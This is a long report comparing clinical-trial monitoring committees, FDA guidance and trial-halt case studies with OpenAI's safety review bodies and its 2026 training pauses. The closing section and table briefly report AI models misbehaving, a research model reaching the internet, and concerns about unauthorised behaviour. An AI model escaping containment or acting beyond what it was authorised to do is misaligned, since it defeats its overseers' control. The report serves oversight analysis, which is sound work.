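A sponsor might also try to replace an inconvenient committee. The draft recommends that charters set out procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, including how to inform the FDA of the reasons. A sponsor that followed this advice would have to tell the FDA why it was disbanding the committee, but it would not need anyone's consent.

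Outsiders can rarely check these arrangements. The FDA may ask for the charter but does not have to. ClinicalTrials.gov, the public US trial registry, includes an optional yes-or-no question on whether a trial has a committee. In 2023 David DeMets, one of the statisticians who developed alpha spending, and several colleagues argued for making charters public. Publication would let researchers compare what a committee was allowed to do with what it did. It should also pose little risk to blinding, because a charter written before the trial contains no results.

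Unpublished trial documents can reveal sponsor influence that a journal article leaves out. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, a 2012 study, examined 12 trials that appeared independent of their sponsors and found signs of sponsor influence in eight. In one, the sponsor could stop the trial, and in another the investigators had to consult the sponsor before stopping. In four, the article stated that the sponsor had no part in the writing, although the protocol said the sponsor would review, approve or help write the manuscript. The sample is small and the study did not focus on monitoring committees, but it supports the case for publishing their charters.

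### The statisticians who hold the codes

Committee members depend on tables that others prepare. In the most secure arrangement, a statistical group outside the sponsor holds the treatment codes and compares the treatment groups. This keeps the results from the sponsor and gives it less chance to choose what the committee sees. The statistical group is separate from the committee, which has its own voting statistician.

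In 2006 the FDA discouraged sponsors from having their own employees prepare interim analyses for the committee, but accepted it if secure procedures kept the results from everyone else at the company. The agency noted that even a discreet employee can give something away through "facial expression or body language". In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA considers a trial best protected when the statisticians who prepare these analyses are outside both the sponsor and the committee and stay out of discussions about changing the design.

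Statisticians from outside the sponsor may know the trial less well. A statistician who doesn't know that one hospital changed its blood pressure monitors halfway through might present the effect of the new monitors as a danger from the drug. The FDA therefore wants these statisticians to be very familiar with the trial as well as independent.

The sponsor may still prepare the data before the statisticians receive them. *Emerging Trends Shaping the Future of Data Monitoring Committees*, from the statistical services company Cytel, describes a compromise in which the sponsor or its contractor builds the datasets without seeing the treatment codes. The independent group then adds the codes and produces the tables and graphs. This protects the blinding, but the sponsor can still affect what the committee sees, for example by deciding whether chest pain counts as a heart problem or a muscle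 problem.

### Minutes and contact with the sponsor

The FDA recommends separate minutes for the part of a meeting that deals with unblinded results. Committees generally keep these minutes to themselves until the trial ends. The sponsor receives a written report, which can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. The agency can ask for the full records after the trial, so members know that someone may check their reasoning. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how long the committee debated a worrying result.

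Some contact with the sponsor is useful because its staff know about problems such as unreliable data from one hospital, and the open part of the meeting allows for this contact. The 2006 guidance allowed sponsors to attend the closed part too, but recommended that members then be able to meet alone. Under the 2024 draft, only the members and the statistician who presents the results attend the closed part.

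A recommendation can itself reveal results. If the committee asks for more heart tests, the sponsor can guess why. The FDA advises committees to give sponsors only the data they need to make a reasonable decision about a recommended change. But a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial will want strong evidence before stopping it. If it sees that evidence and decides to continue, some of its staff will know the results for the rest of the trial. The agency suggests that sponsors limit who sees the data until they have decided.

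Opinions differ on how much a data monitoring committee should share routinely. One survey asked about adaptive conditional power, the estimated chance that a trial will succeed if its results continue as they have so far. Of the 224 people who answered, 80 (36%) thought the committee should share this figure with someone outside it, such as the sponsor or the steering committee. A sponsor that learned the figure was 5% would know its drug was probably failing.

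### The FDA's 2006 guidance and 2024 draft

The 2024 draft keeps most of the earlier advice, but changes several points that affect independence.

| Subject | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials | Committees "not usually warranted" | No general advice against them |
| Independence | A matter of degree | Established when members have no other role in the trial and no important ties to its organisers |
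| Financial ties | None with the sponsor beyond committee fees | None with the sponsor or its direct competitors |
| Statisticians preparing unblinded results | Sponsor's employees discouraged, but acceptable with secure procedures | Best if external to the sponsor and the committee |
| Patients as members | A patient or close relative may be useful | No recommendation |
| Direct contact with the FDA | In rare and urgent cases | When the FDA has relevant and important safety information |

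The rule on competitors closes a gap, since a member with a stake in a rival company could gain if the trial failed. The new description of independence seems less helpful, because a committee can meet it while the sponsor still appoints and pays its members. The 2006 wording described the effect of this on independence more openly.

The agency has changed its advice on early trials more than once. In a 2001 draft it strongly recommended committees for early trials in which the investigator was also the sponsor or the participants faced unusual risk, according to The Gray Sheet's *Data Monitoring Committees Are Useful For High-Risk Phase I/II Trials*. By 2006 it said only that sponsors might wish to consider them in such cases. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) note in *How to Run DMC?* that the 2024 draft has no language against using committees in early trials.

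In July 2026, the FDA still listed the document as a draft and said it was not in effect, so the 2006 guidance remained current, though neither is binding.

Companies and patient groups commented on the draft in 2024. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, asked for separate advice on early trials. PhRMA argued that these trials are exploratory, so the sponsor's team needs the data throughout and an independent statistician may be unnecessary. This argument is reasonable for a cancer trial without a placebo, which has no codes to protect, but less convincing for a trial like the asthma one, where a single statistician could hold the codes, as one did in the LILACS heart trial.

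One passage in the FDA's draft seems to require a committee reviewing certain safety data to remain blinded to whether the drug works. In their comments, AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, objected that the agency had not explained this, and the drug company Regeneron wanted clearer wording. Their comments are reasonable, because elsewhere in the draft the agency expects committees to see both safety and efficacy data so that they can weigh risks against benefits. The restriction makes more sense for a separate safety team that only decides which events to report.

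PhRMA also wanted more flexibility on conflicts of interest, because few people are qualified to serve. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug company, suggested that disclosure could matter as much as the perception of a conflict, particularly in rare diseases with few experts. Disclosure may be enough for a past lecture fee, but it does not change the incentives of someone who owns shares. Still, the concern about a shortage of qualified people seems genuine, as Cytel also reports that more trials need committees while fewer people encounter them in academic work. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked the FDA to restore the advice on including patients.

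ICH E6(R3), the 2025 revision of the international standard for clinical trials, also generally lets the sponsor decide whether to establish a committee. The standard's newer Annex 2 covers trials that use a wider range of data sources, including those conducted partly outside clinics, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*.

Public funders can impose stricter conditions. Since 1998, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required monitoring of the trials it supports. NIH (2026) described a need for more efficient and flexible practices when it announced a webinar on the policy. Its draft of 2 November 2026 would extend the policy to all NIH-supported clinical research, almost two thirds of which consists of studies other than trials. Researchers would need NIH's approval for a monitoring plan based on the study's risks before starting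 work with participants, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Comments are due by 6 January 2027.

### Evidence from surveys and registries

In a survey accompanied by focus groups, committee members said that they could work independently and that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. Only 6 of 72 members (8%) had received any formal training.

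A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of independence, because most recommendations are to continue the trial unchanged, which a sponsor is usually happy to do. If a committee recommends continuing seven times and stopping once, a sponsor that rejects only the recommendation to stop has still accepted 88% of the committee's recommendations. The survey also relied on members' own accounts, and people who have given in to pressure may not recognise or admit it. A better study would look only at recommendations to stop or change a trial and record how the sponsor responded.

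Ethics committees provide another check. The FDA expects them to ask whether a trial with serious risks has a monitoring committee and who belongs to it. But *Survey shows DSMBs' structure, operations* reports that nearly 30% of 95 community members of ethics committees had never heard of monitoring committees. The researchers included these members to represent public opinion, not for their technical expertise, so the scientists on the same ethics committees may well have known more.

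It is also hard to establish how many trials have a committee. The FDA cites a 2012 study by Califf and colleagues as evidence that committees have become more common in trials of modest size. But the trial registry's question about committees is optional, so a blank answer may mean either that there is no committee or that the sponsor skipped the question. A "yes" does not show who the members are or how they are connected to the sponsor. The registry therefore cannot show how many early trials have an independent committee. Requiring sponsors to answer the question, and to name the members once the trial is over, would help.

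### Whether early trials need independent boards

Gail Van Norman, a doctor at the University of Washington, argued in 2021 that early as well as late trials should be required to have independent boards. Early trials involve the most uncertainty about harm, yet the people who choose the next dose often work for the sponsor. In 2006 the FDA was particularly concerned about investigators who also make or sponsor the product, because they may have strong financial and intellectual reasons to continue the trial.

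Early trials also matter more for drug approval than they used to. Kosov and colleagues report that dose-escalation and expansion trials supported FDA approvals of 36 targeted cancer drugs for 46 uses between 2012 and 2023. The FDA approved one of these drugs, avapritinib, in 2020 for a rare stomach and bowel tumour after a phase 1 trial with 43 patients who had the relevant mutation. Drugs are not always tested in a larger trial with an independent committee before approval, so a mistake in an early trial can affect patients outside the trial sooner. Kosov and colleagues use these figures to show that safety review committees are becoming more important, but the figures also strengthen the argument for more outside oversight.

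Insiders know the participants firsthand and can meet quickly, whereas an independent board adds delay and cost. A trial with five cohorts requires four decisions between doses, so if insiders can meet within three days and an outside board needs two weeks, the board adds 44 days in total. This delay would do little harm to the healthy volunteers in the asthma trial, but it could matter a great deal to patients with advanced cancer who are waiting for a place.

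Requiring a board for every phase 1 trial would also take many experts. The EMA counted about 14,700 phase 1 trials in the EU between 2005 and 2016, or roughly 1,300 a year. With three members per board, sponsors would have to fill about 4,000 seats a year in the EU alone, although one person could sit on several boards.

Kosov and colleagues favour including one or two outside members as a compromise, since an outsider may recognise a rare toxicity that the investigators have never seen. In 2006, the FDA made a similar suggestion for internal groups monitoring trials of drugs that treat symptoms, because outside advisers are less committed to the development plan and may notice some problems sooner.

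An outsider's influence depends on the voting rule. The asthma committee has three members, so a single outsider added to it could lose every vote three to one. If the charter required unanimity to raise the dose but allowed any member to call for a pause, the outsider could prevent an escalation without slowing decisions on which everyone agreed.

This compromise seems sufficient when a tablet works in a familiar way and its trial has strict stopping rules. A fully independent board is easier to justify when the drug works in a new way, the participants are especially vulnerable, the investigator has a financial stake, or the trial may lead directly to approval. ACUMEN, the melatonin trial in newborns, plans for outsiders to review every step, so such a board is feasible even when decisions depend on only a few participants. The regulator or ethics committee should decide which trials need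 one, because a sponsor that wants to avoid the delay has a reason to classify its own trial as low-risk.

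## Trials in which the decision to halt was tested

Real trials have not always stopped as promptly as the imaginary asthma trial, in which dosing stopped as soon as one volunteer had a serious reaction. In each of the six trials below, somebody had to act on a problem while the trial was still running.

The trials described in this section overrepresent failures to halt in time. A trial becomes widely known when someone dies, sues or leaks a letter, while a committee's decision to stop at the right dose gets at most a line in a journal article. Suppose 1,000 trials run into real danger, and 950 stop in time and 50 do not. If 40% of the failures become public but only 1% of the timely halts do, outsiders hear of 20 failures and about 10 successes. Two thirds of the known cases are then failures, although the true rate is 5%. These cases can show how a halt goes wrong, but they can't be used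 to estimate how often that happens.

| Trial | Who could stop it | What happened after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| BIA 10-2474, Rennes, 2016 | Sponsor or investigator | Dosing stopped within a day, but after one more dose |
| Gene therapy, Pennsylvania, 1999 | One man who was both sponsor and investigator | The trial continued for almost 15 months, until a participant died |
| Gene therapy for Rett syndrome, 2024 | Sponsor or regulator | The sponsor dropped the high dose within days |
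| Gene therapy for Danon disease, 2025 | Sponsor or regulator | The sponsor paused dosing and the regulator imposed a hold |
| Rofecoxib (VIGOR), 1999 | Sponsor, on a board's advice | The board let the trial run to its end |
| AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial, 2021 | Sponsor, on a board's advice | The board disputed the published results within a day or so |

### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474 was a drug intended mainly for nerve pain. The Portuguese company Bial sponsored its first human trial, which the contract research organisation Biotrial ran in Rennes. In *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), examined how the companies had conducted the trial. France's medicines regulator, ANSM, asked outside experts to look for the cause of the serious incidents, and they published their findings in ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific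 Committee* (2016).

In the first part, 64 healthy volunteers took a single dose of the drug or a placebo. The doses rose from 0.25 mg to 100 mg without a serious adverse event. In another part, four successive cohorts took a daily dose for ten days, the first at 2.5 mg and the next three at 5, 10 and 20 mg. Each cohort had six people on the drug and two on placebo. The fifth cohort started on 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016.

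Bial and Biotrial chose each dose together, as the protocol required. When they approved 50 mg, they did not yet have the drug levels from the 20 mg cohort, so they relied on those from the 10 mg one. The protocol allowed this too. At 10 mg a day, the drug had built up in the body by a factor of about 1.7. If it did the same at 50 mg, the volunteers' exposure would be similar to that from a single dose of:

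50 mg × 1.7 = 85 mg

A daily dose of 50 mg looked safe because other volunteers had already tolerated a single dose of 100 mg. This reasoning assumed that the drug builds up at high doses as it does at low ones. The ANSM experts later found that, with repeated doses of 20 mg or more, exposure rose faster than the dose. In some volunteers on 50 mg, the drug level was still rising at the fifth and sixth doses. Bial's own experts maintained that the earlier data had supported doses below 100 mg.

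The step to 50 mg was also the steepest increase in the daily dose, multiplying it by two and a half after earlier steps that had each doubled it. The experts thought this acceleration had probably contributed significantly to the accident. They also considered the planned maximum of 100 mg excessive, because 5 mg already blocked the drug's target enzyme almost completely. D'Autume and Duhamel accepted that a first trial may test doses above the effective one to establish a safety margin, but would have expected the steps to become smaller as the dose rose.

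One possible early sign had been brief episodes of blurred vision in two volunteers on 10 mg a day. The investigator and the companies' monitoring committee did not consider these relevant, and the episodes did not recur at 20 mg. The inspectors agreed that they were no reason to stop, but thought they should have led to closer neurological monitoring, since the drug acts on the brain.

On Sunday 10 January, the fifth day of dosing, one volunteer fell ill. A doctor saw him four times that day before he went to hospital. The inspectors reconstructed the following hours from medical files and interviews.

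| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, about 18:30 | Other volunteers alert staff to the man's condition |
| 20:23 | Biotrial's on-call doctor asks for his transfer to hospital |
| 21:28 | The hospital registers him |
| Monday, 05:12 | He scores 14 out of 15 on a scale of consciousness |
| 07:30 | The hospital calls its neurology resident back |
| From 08:00 | Biotrial gives the other seven volunteers their sixth dose |
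| About 09:00 | Biotrial phones the hospital for news of him |
| 09:56 | His score has fallen to 8 |
| Early afternoon | Biotrial unblinds his treatment at the hospital's request |
| Later that afternoon | Bial and Biotrial suspend dosing |

Biotrial's doctors knew on Sunday evening that the drug might be responsible, and they mentioned the possible link in the letter transferring the volunteer to hospital. They were still blinded, but six of the eight volunteers were on the drug, so there was at least a 75% chance that he was one of them. The hospital had suggested sending him back if his scan was normal, but Biotrial's duty doctor refused because the clinic could not monitor him properly. Even so, staff told the inspectors they had expected him to return, and one said nobody had asked themselves the question.

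The investigator or the sponsor could have stopped the Monday dose, since the protocol let either halt a cohort at any time. The volunteers could have refused their capsules, but nobody told them how the man was or asked them to confirm their consent. The regulator could not act because it did not know about his condition. No stopping rule forced a decision. The protocol suspended dose escalation if at least four of the eight people in a cohort had severe reactions of the same kind, but it had no rule for a serious reaction and none for stopping doses within a cohort. The EMA's current minimum rule for serious reactions would have applied on Sunday evening.

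Biotrial disputed the criticism, arguing that the hospital had a duty to keep it informed, that no significant new medical information existed at 08:00, and that no law required it to seek fresh consent after every adverse event. D'Autume and Duhamel replied that protecting the volunteers was the investigator's job, so Biotrial should have phoned before dosing. If it had, Biotrial would have learned that the man had not improved and that doctors had again requested an urgent brain scan. That was reason enough to wait, even if the sharpest recorded fall in his condition came after 08:00.

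The man died on 17 January. Four of the other five people on the drug developed neurological symptoms, two mildly, and the fifth had none. The sixth dose had raised their total intake from 250 to 300 mg, and it is unclear whether skipping it would have spared any of them. Dosing a sentinel pair one day ahead, as in the asthma trial, would not have helped, because the harm appeared only on the fifth day. The ANSM experts therefore recommended staggering the start of repeated dosing within a cohort and waiting for drug-level results from the dose immediately below.

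Bial and Biotrial did not tell the regulator until 14 January, three days after suspending the trial. Biotrial relied on the seven-day limit for reporting a life-threatening reaction. The inspectors said that a suspension for safety reasons had to be reported immediately, since other trials might be using similar drugs, though they conceded that the rules were vague.

Neither the regulator nor the ethics committee had commented on the escalation plan when they approved the trial. Biotrial accounted for 55 of the 72 drug protocols the ethics committee reviewed from 2013 to 2015, and the committee's website directed people who wanted to join phase 1 trials to the company. The inspectors found no breach of the rules in this, but thought that such a close relationship could make the committee less vigilant.

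Afterwards, the hospital contacted everyone else who had taken the drug and offered them a neurological examination and a brain scan. By April 2016, these had revealed nothing that the ANSM experts linked to the drug. The inspectors wanted Biotrial to lose its authorisation unless it quickly adopted a plan to correct its failings. The health ministry also ordered inspections of early-phase sites across France. *Results of the 2017 inspection campaign of French phase I/II research sites* (2020) describes visits to all 30 fully authorised sites in the Paris region. The EMA's 2017 guideline revision also followed the accident.

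### The gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died

Biotrial's protocol had no rule that would have stopped dosing. An earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania had a strict stopping rule, but according to the FDA, the man in charge did not follow it.

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited shortage of a liver enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. The phase 1 trial he joined used a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, to carry a working copy of the gene into the liver. Gelsinger died on 17 September 1999, four days after the injection, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Researcher Could Lose Drug-Testing Privileges*.

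Under the protocol, one case of Grade III (roughly, severe) toxicity would halt the study. Two cases of the milder Grade II would pause it until the investigators, two ethics committees and the FDA had accepted an explanation. The FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002) charged James Wilson, who led the trial, with continuing after two participants had Grade III rises in liver enzymes. The agency dated one rise to 25 June 1998, almost 15 months before Gelsinger's death.

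The ethics committees could have intervened, but the FDA alleged that Wilson's reports misled them. In August 1998 he told Penn's committee that just over half the participants had enzyme rises of less than 1.5 times the upper limit of normal, but did not disclose that one person had reached 7.9 times the limit. An accompanying table covered only the first 48 hours after the infusion, although some of the harm appeared later. On 9 August 1999, less than six weeks before Gelsinger died, another report stated that "no serious adverse effects have occurred as a result of this study". According to the FDA, participants in more than one dose cohort had already had Grade III toxicities by then.

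Wilson replied that later annual reports had contained the correct figures. The FDA answered that a correction one year late could not help a committee decide whether to keep raising the dose. The FDA seems right, because the next cohorts had already received their doses by the time the correct figures arrived.

The FDA's role is less clear. According to its notice, the agency had required an extra participant in the fourth dose cohort after one Grade III reaction. It therefore knew of at least one event that met the stopping rule and allowed the trial to continue. Reports of the other toxicities would have better informed the FDA and the ethics committees, but their absence cannot fully explain the agency's decision to let the trial continue.

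The trial also gave one person two roles that should check each other, since Wilson was its sponsor and had signed as its investigator. He also had a financial interest in Genovo, a gene therapy company. University correspondence from 1994, cited by the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson, set out the shares he was to hold. A safety review committee with outside members might have compared the liver results with the protocol and insisted on a halt.

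The eligibility rules may also have failed to protect participants. The FDA charged Wilson with enrolling a man whose ammonia level was 91 micromoles the day before his infusion, above the limit of 70. The published notice does not identify the man. Gelsinger's family similarly alleged in a lawsuit that his condition should have excluded him, CBS News reported when the university settled.

The trial ended the month Gelsinger died. Four months later, the FDA halted all human gene therapy research at Penn, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Breaking News* (2000). In March 2000 the agency refused to lift the ban, and the university complained that the FDA had discounted several of its answers (The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000)).

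The government's case ended in a 2005 settlement, described in Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). Penn and a children's hospital in Washington each paid just over $500,000. The agreement barred Wilson from sponsoring FDA-regulated trials for five years and required outside supervision of any clinical research he did under it. He, two colleagues and the institutions admitted nothing and maintained that their conduct had been lawful, so the FDA's charges remain allegations. Penn hired an independent contractor to monitor its clinical research and created an office to check high-risk studies. The FDA increased its inspections of gene therapy trials.

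### Gene therapy halts in 2024 and 2025

A halt is especially urgent in a gene therapy trial because a dose of virus stays in the body, whereas a volunteer who reacts to a tablet can stop taking it. A halt can therefore protect only volunteers who have not yet received their dose.

In November 2024 the American company Neurogene reported a serious reaction in its trial of NGN-401, a treatment for Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that mainly affects girls. The patient was the third to receive the high dose, which contained three times as much virus as the low one. The reaction was severe inflammation of a kind doctors had seen before with large doses of such viruses, and she later died. Neurogene stopped using the high dose. About a week after first disclosing the reaction, it announced that the FDA had allowed the trial to continue at the low dose.

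The sponsor acted first in this case, and the halt covered one dose level instead of the whole trial. The results from the earlier high-dose patients were little reassurance, because even if a dose harms one person in three, two people in a row will escape harm 44% of the time.

In May 2025, Rocket Pharmaceuticals paused dosing in its trial of RP-A501 after a patient developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from the blood vessels. RP-A501 is a gene therapy for Danon disease, which weakens the heart. The patient died, and the FDA imposed a clinical hold on 23 May. The company suspected a drug it had recently added to the regimen to control the immune response, so the dose of virus was not necessarily the cause.

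The FDA lifted the hold on 20 August, after 89 days. Rocket stopped using the added drug and cut the dose of virus by over 40%. It planned to treat the next three patients one at a time, at least four weeks apart, whereas the Rennes volunteers on 50 mg were not spaced out in this way.

Both sponsors seem to have responded quickly, but most of the public information comes from their own announcements. These contain little about what any monitoring committee saw or advised, so it is hard to tell whether the companies stopped on their own initiative or because a committee urged them to.

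### Rofecoxib and the VIGOR trial

The VIGOR trial, which began in 1999, compared the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older one, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The sponsor, Merck, wanted to show that rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems. An outside board monitored safety and could see the results for each group.

In November 1999 the board learned that 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. National Public Radio published these figures in 2006, using documents from lawsuits against Merck. If the drugs had been equally safe, a split this uneven would have occurred by chance only about once in 1,400 times, which would be below even the strict Haybittle-Peto threshold of 0.001. The board found the trend worrying but thought the events were still few, and agreed to meet again the following month. In December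 the difference was still about twofold, and the board again let the trial continue but asked Merck to plan a separate analysis of heart problems.

The board had a scientific reason to hesitate, because VIGOR had no placebo group. The difference could mean either that rofecoxib damaged the heart or that naproxen protected it, and Merck later favoured the second explanation. But the distinction hardly mattered to patients in the trial, since those on rofecoxib were doing worse than they would have on naproxen. The board also had to weigh the worse heart outcomes against rofecoxib's benefit to the stomach, which the trial later confirmed.

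The board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, and his wife owned about $73,000 of stock in Merck, the trial's sponsor, according to the same report. Near the end of the trial he also agreed to 12 days of consulting for Merck over two years at $5,000 a day. Either tie would disqualify a chair under the FDA's 2006 guidance. Nobody can show that the money influenced him, and the other members also had a say, but the decision was close enough that the chair should have had no financial ties to the sponsor.

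VIGOR ended in March 2000. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results that November, reporting 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. In December 2005 the journal's editors issued an expression of concern because the article had left out three more heart attacks on rofecoxib. These had occurred after the cut-off date for heart problems, which was earlier than the one for stomach problems.

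The FDA added information about heart risks to rofecoxib's label in 2002. In a later trial, APPROVe, patients taking the drug had more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. The monitoring board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck agreed. Unlike the VIGOR board, it did not have to consider whether the comparison drug was protecting people, because the comparison was with placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, almost five years after the VIGOR board first saw the difference in its own trial.

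### AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial

On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide because a British participant had developed neurological symptoms. British regulators allowed the trial there to resume after 6 days, on 12 September. The American trial restarted after 47 days, on 23 October, once the FDA had completed its review.

The later dispute concerned the results of the American trial, which had more than 32,000 participants. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness, based on an interim analysis of 141 cases with a February cut-off. The monitoring board, which had already seen more recent data, wrote to the company and the US government agencies supporting the trial. It objected that the announcement relied on outdated information and might give an incomplete view of the vaccine's efficacy.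 The Washington Post reported that the board had seen estimates of 69% to 74%.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had set up the board, made the objection public shortly after midnight on 23 March. Two days later, AstraZeneca published an analysis of 190 cases that put efficacy at 76%, slightly below the company's earlier figure of 79%. The board had objected that the company chose a more flattering figure when a newer one was available. It had not questioned the vaccine's safety or asked for the trial to stop.

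The case shows that a board's objection can reach the public if someone other than the sponsor receives it. The members had no power to correct the announcement themselves, and confidentiality normally prevents a board from discussing unblinded results in public. The government institute could publish the objection within hours because the board had sent it the letter. In an ordinary industry trial, the letter might have gone only to AstraZeneca.

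## Review bodies at OpenAI and the training pauses of 2026

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice like the asthma committee's when they decide whether what they know about one model justifies building or releasing a more powerful one. A scaling decision is a decision to start, continue or enlarge the training of a more capable model. A release decision makes a model available outside the company. The two decisions are separate because a model can do harm before its release, while staff are training it, testing it or using it in their own work.

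OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, halted work on its models several times in 2026. Under its published procedure, an internal group gives advice, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can intervene. OpenAI gave reasons for each halt, but who made the decisions is not public.

### The chain of decision

The procedure comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. It covers abilities that could cause severe harm, for example in biology or hacking, and sets two thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI commits to not releasing it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. A model would reach Critical in cybersecurity if, for example,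 it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

The Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across OpenAI. It judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The advisory group is made up of insiders, like a safety review committee, but it can only make recommendations, like a data monitoring committee, and the leaders it advises are also insiders. If the group concludes that a half-trained model has reached Critical and recommends stopping the training, leaders who think the tests exaggerated the model's abilities can continue anyway. The board committee is then the only remaining check, and it has to learn of the dispute in time to act.

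In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the EU's code of practice for AI developers and with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking this framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by members of two advocacy groups, compared the two documents and found the newer one weaker. The newer document lacks the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches Critical, does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds, and applies largely to models used outside the company. If this comparison is right, OpenAI's strongest promises about training are in the earlier document, which is harder to enforce.

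### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a company that could raise money from investors. In October 2025 that company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions.

When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board, though he can observe the board's meetings. The company must also supply the nonprofit with staff and resources at no cost and publish a yearly report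 on its progress towards the mission.

The committee's powers clearly cover releases. The table shows how far they seem to apply to earlier stages, based on the wording that Not For Private Gain quotes and summarises.

| Power | Training | Use inside the company | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review safety practices | Yes, as part of "model development" | Probably | Yes |
| Approve company actions on safety and security | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
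| Require measures that reduce risk | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Order a halt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

The committee can therefore oversee training, but it is uncertain whether it can stop a training run. The power to require measures against risk could include stopping a run, since sometimes no other measure would work, but the terms mention only a halt to releases. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract that gives the committee its approval right and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain was still asking for both in September 2026.

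The uncertainty matters in practice because the incident that led to the first pause of 2026 happened during internal testing. A committee that could halt only releases would have had no power to prevent it.

### Whether the committee has used its power

Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel with authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in the article that the committee considers the whole range of safety and security problems, not only threats to humanity's existence.

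The best public evidence that the committee uses this authority is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody pushed back.

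Two formal requests show that the power exists in practice. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A company might accept a week's delay but resist one that cost it a quarter's revenue. The testimony also predates the halts of that summer and autumn, so it can't show what part the committee played in them.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to give out grants. In September 2026 the nonprofit also had no chief executive.

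Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general's terms require a second such director by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named one when the campaign reported in September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. If the committee still has four members and decides by majority, Kolter could vote to restrain the company and lose three to one to members who also sit on its board.

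Some of this criticism rests on missing information. The campaign considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, so it is not a neutral observer. The committee has no public staff list, but the company could be lending it people under an unpublished support agreement. Directors who sit on both boards must also put the mission first on safety questions in either role.

According to the campaign's report, OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the July incident. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his full view of the nonprofit's role. Still, his description fits poorly with terms that say the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check the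 company's work.

### The joint board with Microsoft

The right to approve a decision is of little use if people can go ahead without asking. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

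Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only because an employee mentioned it to one of them.

The people running a small test may not have thought of it as a release, although members of the public were using the model. A charter could prevent this by defining a release as any use by people outside the company. A technical lock, like the one in the ACUMEN trial's dosing system, would be safer still, because nobody would have to remember to ask.

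### The halts of 2026

The table lists OpenAI's halts between July and October 2026.

| Start | What OpenAI halted | Evidence it gave | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Some research use of its strongest models, and two weeks of training | The incident and signs of misbehaviour in other models | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| 7 August | Work on a model called Astra that did not meet new security controls | Tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Moving each task to a more secure environment |
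| By 18 August | Its largest planned training run | The incident and the evidence about Astra | New safety and security requirements; restarted on 28 August |
| September | Training, testing and some use of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Repairs and attempts to break through them; resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | No criterion in the announcement |

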